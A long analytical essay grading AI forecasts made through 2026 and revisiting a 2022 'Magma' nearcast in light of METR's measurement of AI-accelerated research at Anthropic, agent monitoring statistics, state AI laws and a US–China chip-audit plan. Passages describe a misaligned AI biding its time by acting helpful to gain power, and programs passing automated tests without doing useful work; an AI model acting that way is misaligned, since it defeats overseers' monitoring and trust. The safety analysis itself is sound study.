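By the middle of August, about 60% of the way through the forecasting period, AI had clearly done two of the tasks, probably done a third and arguably done a fourth. At a steady pace towards five by the end of the period, it would have done three by then. Her case for faster progress therefore depends on how easily AI did some of the tasks and how close it was to doing others.

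The ten results are also weak evidence of her calibration. If her 80% is right and the five easier tasks are independent, AI has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing all five and about a 94% chance of completing at least three. If the true probability were only 60%, it would still have about a 68% chance of completing at least three. Distinguishing a good forecaster from an overconfident one takes dozens of such questions.

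Some of the grading required interpretation. Cotra used two AI models to help her, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. One answer was that an AI had probably organised one without anybody documenting it, and the other was that it probably had not. She leaned towards the second but marked the question unclear. The mathematics paper was ambiguous because AI could produce results good enough for a top journal, but several people told her that it could not explain them well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she counted the forecast as beaten "in spirit". A planner could avoid this ambiguity by asking separately about the theorem and the paper.

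One of Cotra's numerical forecasts failed much sooner. She had predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026, at 50% reliability, would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to about 40 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. In March, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), Cotra guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

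She also doubted that anyone could measure it. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was already 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and the model could sometimes do 14 of them. When models improve quickly, the test a forecaster planned to use for grading can become too easy to measure them, so it helps to name a backup measure when writing the question.

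Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research, to which she had given 10% for 2026. She had picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. A forecaster who sees AI make fast progress on such tasks should expect slower progress on work that is hard to describe, like organising the wedding.

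### Which way the errors ran

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider group of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Developments they said would take six months usually took between six and eighteen. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, though it underestimated revenue. In its scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

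Hardly anyone expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem as early as September 2026, when OpenAI published an AI solution to one. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. Todd, who had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. A forecaster can't correct a mistake about how these abilities relate just by making every predicted date earlier.

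Todd's comparison is better evidence against forecasters who expected existing trends to slow before 2026 than it is for the rest of *AI 2027*. The scenario's early years mostly extend those trends, so a forecaster who expected them to continue and then stop would have scored about as well so far.

### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since publishing the scenario, for three main milestones:

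- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to program.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the best human researchers and no AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each may arrive at a different time, so a forecaster can show a change of mind only by giving two dates for the same milestone. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that newspapers had compared the single most likely year from April 2025 with a median from the following winter, which made the change look larger than it was. These are the two authors' median dates for top-expert-dominating AI:

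| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The dates moved later during 2025 partly because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and partly because the team changed its methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before then.

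They moved back in the spring. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone saves

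4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3 months,

so about a third of his revision could have come from a change in where he placed the finish line.

In August the team added two methods that do not use the time horizon. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

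5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. If it doubled every 3.5 months, roughly what the team got from Anthropic's staff surveys after an adjustment, the answer would be 15 months, or November 2027.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. A fourth estimate, from the grading of *AI 2027*, put an Automated Coder in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or early 2028 at 60%. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it would be from four independent teams, because the same few people chose the inputs. The project acknowledges that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming what they already thought.

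Before the August update, the team had never made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. The update also specified that the forecasts assumed AI would advance as fast as technically feasible, so a planner who wants an unconditional date has to estimate the chance of a slowdown separately.

### The surprise of November 2026

The next revision came within three months. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. In even the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. The study was the biggest reason they all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance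 of arriving before 2028.

A result that a model considers so unlikely should reduce trust in the model. Suppose a planner is 80% sure that the model is sound and 20% sure of an alternative that gave the result a 30% chance. After seeing the result, the planner's confidence in the model should be

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.35.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. One of their new estimates still used the old model but kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. This estimate relies on a few simulations from a model that had just failed, so it deserves less weight. Simpler extrapolations, which did not depend on the full model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

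The surprise also shows a weakness in using a single pace multiplier. On this measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nineteen months after publication, it had reached the point that the scenario reaches after 24 months, a multiplier of 24/19 ≈ 1.26. Yet in February, the closely related measure of uplift had been well behind schedule. A constant multiplier is least reliable when AI progress speeds up further AI progress, which is the period the scenario's readers care about most.

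Others thought the new forecast went too far. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought that many people were making revisions they should have made months earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that evidence of AI speeding up AI research helps predict when AI will automate that research, but does not show that the automated researchers would soon surpass experts in every other field. Progress in those fields may depend on data that takes time to collect. People with long timelines have usually doubted that automating AI research would quickly lead to superhuman ability in every field, so the evidence gives them little reason to change their minds about it.

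A forecaster who learns something should sometimes move later and sometimes earlier, so the reversals alone do not show that the forecasts are worthless. If the direction of the next revision were predictable, the forecaster should already have made it. The size of the revisions is more troubling. A planner who started a two-year project after reading the August update would have had good reason to regret it by November. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan should not depend on having more time than 2027 allows, and should not fail if the crucial events come later.

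### What accurate predictions leave untested

Strategic advice depends on both the events in a scenario and the claim that some action would improve the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues explicitly did not offer *AI 2027* as a recommendation, and the years graded so far come before its two endings diverge. Even if every figure for 2025 and 2026 had been exactly right, readers would know no more about whether slowing down after the committee's vote would save anyone.

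The outcome itself may reveal little about the advice. Suppose a company in Magma's position spends six months testing its most powerful system, and things go well. An observer had thought it equally likely that testing raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% and that it makes no difference. The success should move the observer's confidence in testing from 50% to only

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%.

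There will be very few such cases, perhaps only one, and nobody will see what would have happened without the testing.

A planner can still test some of the steps that advice relies on. Karnofsky wanted Magma to publish demonstrations of AI deceiving its supervisors, partly so that other companies would take more care. A planner could therefore predict that if a leading company publishes such a demonstration, at least two competitors will announce changes to their safety tests within six months. If competitors repeatedly don't, the advice needs another reason. The AI Futures Project, Cotra and the organisers of the 2025 survey graded predictions about abilities, money, computing power, risk ratings and public opinion, but none about what an intervention would achieve.

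## Checking the 2022 nearcast against the world of 2026

Besides scoring events, Karnofsky suggested getting feedback by asking every so often what people should do if transformative AI were about to arrive, and watching how the answer changed as the world did. He didn't think this was a good way to learn, but AI strategy had few better ones. His own nearcast, now four years old, is a natural first trial of this method.

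The Magma premise was a planning assumption, not a prediction, so a condition that no longer holds is not a mistake. It is still useful to identify which advice depended on that condition.

### Training methods and the inside of a model

In the nearcast, Magma trains its model with human feedback on diverse tasks, and automated tests mark some of the work. Leading companies still train neural networks by trial and error, but they now train far more on tasks a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. They may also have stopped making single training runs much bigger. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, with extreme uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

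The condition roughly holds, and so does the danger Cotra described, but the weak point has moved from human judges, who may approve bad work because it looks good, to automated tests. Programs that do nothing useful except pass the test may be accepted thousands of times before anybody looks. Magma therefore needs people who can design tests that are hard to cheat, as well as the AI critics that Shlegeris favoured. It should also expect uneven progress, because this kind of training works best where answers are easy to check. Karnofsky wanted Magma's AI to help align its successor, and much of that work is hard to check, so turning safety questions into tasks with checkable answers has become more valuable.

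Karnofsky also assumed that people would know little about what goes on inside a model, which is still true. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of how models work inside.

A company that can't interpret its models' internal workings has to monitor their behaviour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces figures on this monitoring, and a Chinese news report from IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details. In August 2026, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people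 review the 50 or so that seem most urgent, or about one in 2,000.

Such monitoring suits models that misbehave occasionally, but Karnofsky was more worried about a model that never does. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to wait and be as helpful as possible, because people would keep handing it more power. Researchers might find signs of deceptive thinking inside the model, but he doubted that these would convince anyone if it had always behaved well. His 2022 advice to offer a system fake opportunities to seize power was meant for this case, and nothing in the four years since is a reason to drop it.

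### The shrinking lead

Karnofsky assumed Magma would have 6 to 24 months before any competitor deployed anything comparable. The AI Futures Project put the gap between the top American companies in late 2025 at zero to two months. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* later called the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call".

Most of Phase 1 depends on this condition. In the invented example from the discussion of Magma's goals, a year of safety work cut the risk from Magma's own AI from 20% to 5% and the total risk from 24% to 13%. Suppose the work reduces the risk evenly over the year and Magma has only two months. Its own risk falls to 17.5%, while other developers pose a risk of about 0.7% in the meantime. The total is

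1 − 0.993 × 0.825 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22,

hardly better than deploying at once.

Karnofsky also allowed that Magma's closest rivals might be as cautious as Magma, so a small lead would not necessarily mean little time. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, though a favourable response does not commit them to slowing down. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time.

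*Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, suggests what would make such promises hold. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), it finds that rival companies can slow down together if they have enough trust and can see some of one another's technical progress. Outside inspections therefore become more valuable as the lead shrinks, while Karnofsky's deals between a recognised leader and its rivals become less valuable.

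### How much of the research AI now does

Cotra's 2022 story left out any speed-up of AI research before Magma deployed its model. METR's study of Anthropic is the best public evidence of how far reality has moved from that simplification.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method in full. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

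The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, writes Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the extra 0.9, that gives

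1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that surprised the AI Futures Project.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

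It makes a big difference which figure is right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies for the researchers themselves. She now works at METR but took no part in the study. Her argument goes roughly as follows. Let c be the growth rate of the computing power used for training, and s the growth rate of software efficiency, meaning how much ability a company gets from the same computing power. Overall ability then grows at c + s. To double this rate when computing power grows no faster than before, software efficiency has to grow x times as fast:

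2(c + s) = c + xs, so x = 2 + c/s.

If c is between half of s and all of it, x is between 2.5 and 3, the range Cotra suggests. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in software grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of x². Cotra allows for uncertainty by taking x as 2 to 3, so AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as fast. The easiest discoveries also come first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. She therefore settles on 10 times, though she is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

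If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same equation with c = s gives x = 1.8. Researchers then need to be only about three times as fast, without allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make.

Anthropic used a different method for its own figures. It sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Its AI model, Claude, investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated. IT之家 reports that, by this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and that none of the work was fully autonomous. "Led" roughly means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

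When a company's model rates its own importance, the rating is weak evidence about the absolute level. The rise since February is better evidence if the ratings were equally generous in both months. 26% of the work may also account for much more or less than 26% of the value, since choosing which experiment to run can matter more than running it.

Two parts of the 2022 advice need to change, starting with the order of the phases. Karnofsky had Magma make one system reliably safe in Phase 1 and then use it to work on its successors in Phase 2, but Anthropic is using AI to build the next generation while its safety methods are still imperfect. Before Phase 1 ends, developers therefore need safeguards for AI that does research.

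The second is the attention Karnofsky paid to deployment. The scores of unreleased models rule out the view that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. Anyone who looks only at released models can still argue for that view, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company can speed up its research with a model that it never sells, so rules that apply only on release would come too late. Tests should happen before staff start using a new model in their own research.

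### An economy that still looks ordinary

The world economy is growing at about 3% a year, still far below Karnofsky's upper limit of 30%. Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously, reaching an annual rate of around $65 billion in September 2026, but that is only about 0.05% of world output of around $120 trillion.

So far, the world has resembled the Magma premise, an ordinary economy with transformative AI close at hand, more than Karnofsky expected. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* that Amodei warned swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Magma's leaders had good reason to think transformative AI was near,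 and the leaders of at least one real company could now argue that they do too.

But the decisions look like those of a slow takeoff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April and had reached Opus 5.5 by the autumn. Planners now need advice for a series of small decisions that together bring momentous change within a few years, which strengthens the case for a yearly limit on total risk. Growth statistics are also no use as a warning, because an official who waited for them to move would have missed all the acceleration that METR measured.

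### Oversight without an IAIA

Nobody has created anything like IAIA. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (June 2026) described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He thought neither was meaningfully regulated and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

Some AI laws now exist, which Karnofsky's 2022 premise did not include. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that this fairly light law came almost three years after ChatGPT. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to a November 2026 report by The Paypers. A similar law in Illinois is the first state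 law to require independent annual audits of these developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July, but the audits start only in 2028. A July amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

These dates matter because many of the forecasters who revised their views in November expect the crucial events in 2027. A planner who in 2022 would have worked on designing a future regulator should now ask what officials can do with their existing powers, and how quickly a legislature could bring an audit forward.

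METR's study is the closest thing so far to an IAIA inspection. METR now has some of the measurement methods and trained people that Karnofsky wanted in 2022, but it has no legal right to enter a developer's premises. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. Karnofsky had foreseen this difficulty with sharing evidence of danger. An official inspector could at least pass such evidence to a government in confidence.

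The study also showed how much a company's public statements can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions were defensible, but a legislator could have learned how close the company was to its own threshold only from the private one. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

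Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would be an improvement, though the company could still withdraw that access. A legal right of access for inspectors would therefore add more today than it would have in 2022, when few people were available to do inspections.

### Karnofsky's advice in 2025

In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, before most of the changes METR measured, Karnofsky said that work on AI risk had changed. People who worried about AI used to spend their time on theory or on persuading others to care, he thought, and they rarely found out whether they had achieved anything. He now listed 39 projects with clear goals, such as training deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, preventing anyone from building secret loyalties into a model during training, and training AI to do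 alignment research.

He also had a more definite idea of what a careful company is for. It can develop safety measures that competitors can copy with little time or expense, try out policies that regulators might later require, and collect evidence about what advanced AI can do. Such measures suit a company with a lead of only a few weeks, because they take little time.

Karnofsky gave humanity close to 0 out of 10 for its handling of AI but put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 50% even if people stayed reckless. His hope rests on a period when AI is roughly as capable as humans and perhaps somewhat misaligned, but not consistently trying to gain power. Fairly simple precautions might then be enough to get useful work out of it, and a few months could yield millions of person-years of research. Producing one million person-years in three months would take four million AI workers at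 human speed, or fewer if they were faster. This is Phase 2 of the 2022 plan, except that the AI no longer has to be reliably aligned before the company uses it.

In the interview, he said he doesn't regard the race as a coordination failure because many people in the industry don't believe in the danger or don't mind it. He expected them to celebrate if Anthropic dropped out, and he thought progress would slow only slightly even if everybody who shared his concerns left the field.

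An invented example shows what follows from this. Two companies can race, in which case each expects a profit worth 50, or slow down together, in which case each expects 40. Racing also carries a risk r of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 1,000. Slowing down together is better for a company if

50 − 1,000r < 40, that is, if r is above 1%.

If both companies put r at 10%, their problem is trust, and an agreement with reliable inspections solves it. If one of them puts r at 0.1%, it would turn down the agreement even if it trusted the other completely. Someone would have to change its mind or force it to comply.

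A post on the AI Impacts blog reaches a related view. It accepts that the companies are racing but argues that going fast may not serve even their selfish interests. If so, evidence about r is more useful than any contract. Karnofsky is less optimistic about persuasion, and said he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

Readers have a reason to be cautious about his argument. He works at Anthropic and his wife is its president and co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in the view that a careful company should stay in the race. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the public reactions of Altman and Musk in 2026 are slight evidence that more of the players might accept a slowdown than he thought.

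### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a blogger who also wrote some of the plan's text, describes the plan as a wish list, not a prediction. The scenario starts from a world like that of *AI 2027*, except that the American government makes only good decisions. Every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to get around the scenario's agreement.

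The central proposal is a deal between the United States and China that works even if each expects the other to cheat. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips, a secret project using them would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

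Both countries then raise the permitted level of AI together, as fast as they safely can. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep it in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries monitors it. They use it to solve the alignment problem. In the story, people trust AI enough by about 2040 to give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.

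The pause can't last forever, because treaties collapse, hidden projects make progress and better chips make dangerous AI easier to build in secret. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two, which is still at least five times the longest delay Magma could count on.

The plan's weakest point in late 2026 is its start date. Equipment for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to prepare, so even if work began today, it would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028. If research is fully automated during 2027, the inspectors will start work after the automation they were meant to control. This makes early work on verification more urgent than anything else in the plan, and gives governments a reason to consider cruder measures in the meantime, such as counting large data centres, which are hard to hide.

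Political agreement may take longer than the equipment. An analysis from Fudan University finds that Anthropic's own proposal for a conditional pause similarly requires laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification and the participation of both the United States and China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for US legislation in November and listed steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

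### Changes in the world and changes of mind

To tell whether new advice comes from a changed premise or from changed reasoning, a planner can apply the 2022 reasoning to the new premise. If that yields the new advice, the changed premise is enough to explain the difference.

| Advice in 2022 | Advice in 2025–2026 | Likely cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Use the leader's spare months for safety | Get companies or governments to create the time | The lead shrank and research sped up |
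| Prepare the ground for a regulator | Pass binding rules and let inspectors in | Evaluators can now do some of the measuring |
| Look for training methods that might make AI safe | Carry out dozens of well-defined projects | Models became capable enough to experiment on |
| Seek deals that reduce the pressure to race | Give determined racers cheap safety measures to copy | Mostly a change of mind |
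| An agency persuades governments with good arguments | Two governments audit each other's chips | Different authors, and less time |

The first row passes the test most clearly. If Magma had two months instead of two years, Karnofsky's own reasoning would lead to his fallback of government suppression. Amodei says that recent months convinced him to call for a slower pace, which is also a response to events. A sceptic could add that a company in the lead loses less from a slowdown.

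Karnofsky's view that rivals in the race don't want to slow down doesn't follow from any of the changed conditions. The shorter lead would more naturally make deals seem urgent. He may have learned something from dealing with the companies, or he may have come to emphasise a belief he already held. He moved to Anthropic at about the same time, so the two explanations are hard to separate from outside.

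Karnofsky wrote the 2022 nearcast, and a team with different views on alignment and government wrote Plan A, so some of the difference between them would exist even if both had appeared on the same day. A cleaner test would have the same planner reread the old nearcast, change one condition at a time, and write down the new advice before reading anyone else's.

### What one repetition taught

Karnofsky ruled out the case in which Magma has no time to spare, because that case leaves the company little to decide, but it turned out to be close to reality. A nearcaster should write at least a page on whatever the premise excludes for convenience, especially if someone else would make the decision in the excluded case. The same goes for Cotra's decision to leave out AI that speeds up AI research.

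The comparison also suggests that conditional advice lasts longer than specific numbers. Recommendations for what to do if careful developers can't keep their lead, for example, were still usable in 2026, but figures such as 6 to 24 months were not.

METR's verdict that the July models were low-risk does not show whether any of the advice was good. The models could have been low-risk because Anthropic had taken precautions like those Karnofsky wanted, or only because they could not yet do much harm. Only the first explanation would count in favour of the advice.

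Advice based on a nearcast can also change the conditions the nearcast assumed. Critics of Anthropic, for example, object that a safety-minded company at the frontier encourages everyone else to race.

The shrinking lead strengthens this objection. If Anthropic had stayed out of the race, OpenAI might now have a lead long enough to use some of it for safety work. Karnofsky answers that other companies would have taken the money and much of the talent, and would have cared less about the danger. Nobody can test either claim, because both are about what would have happened without Anthropic.
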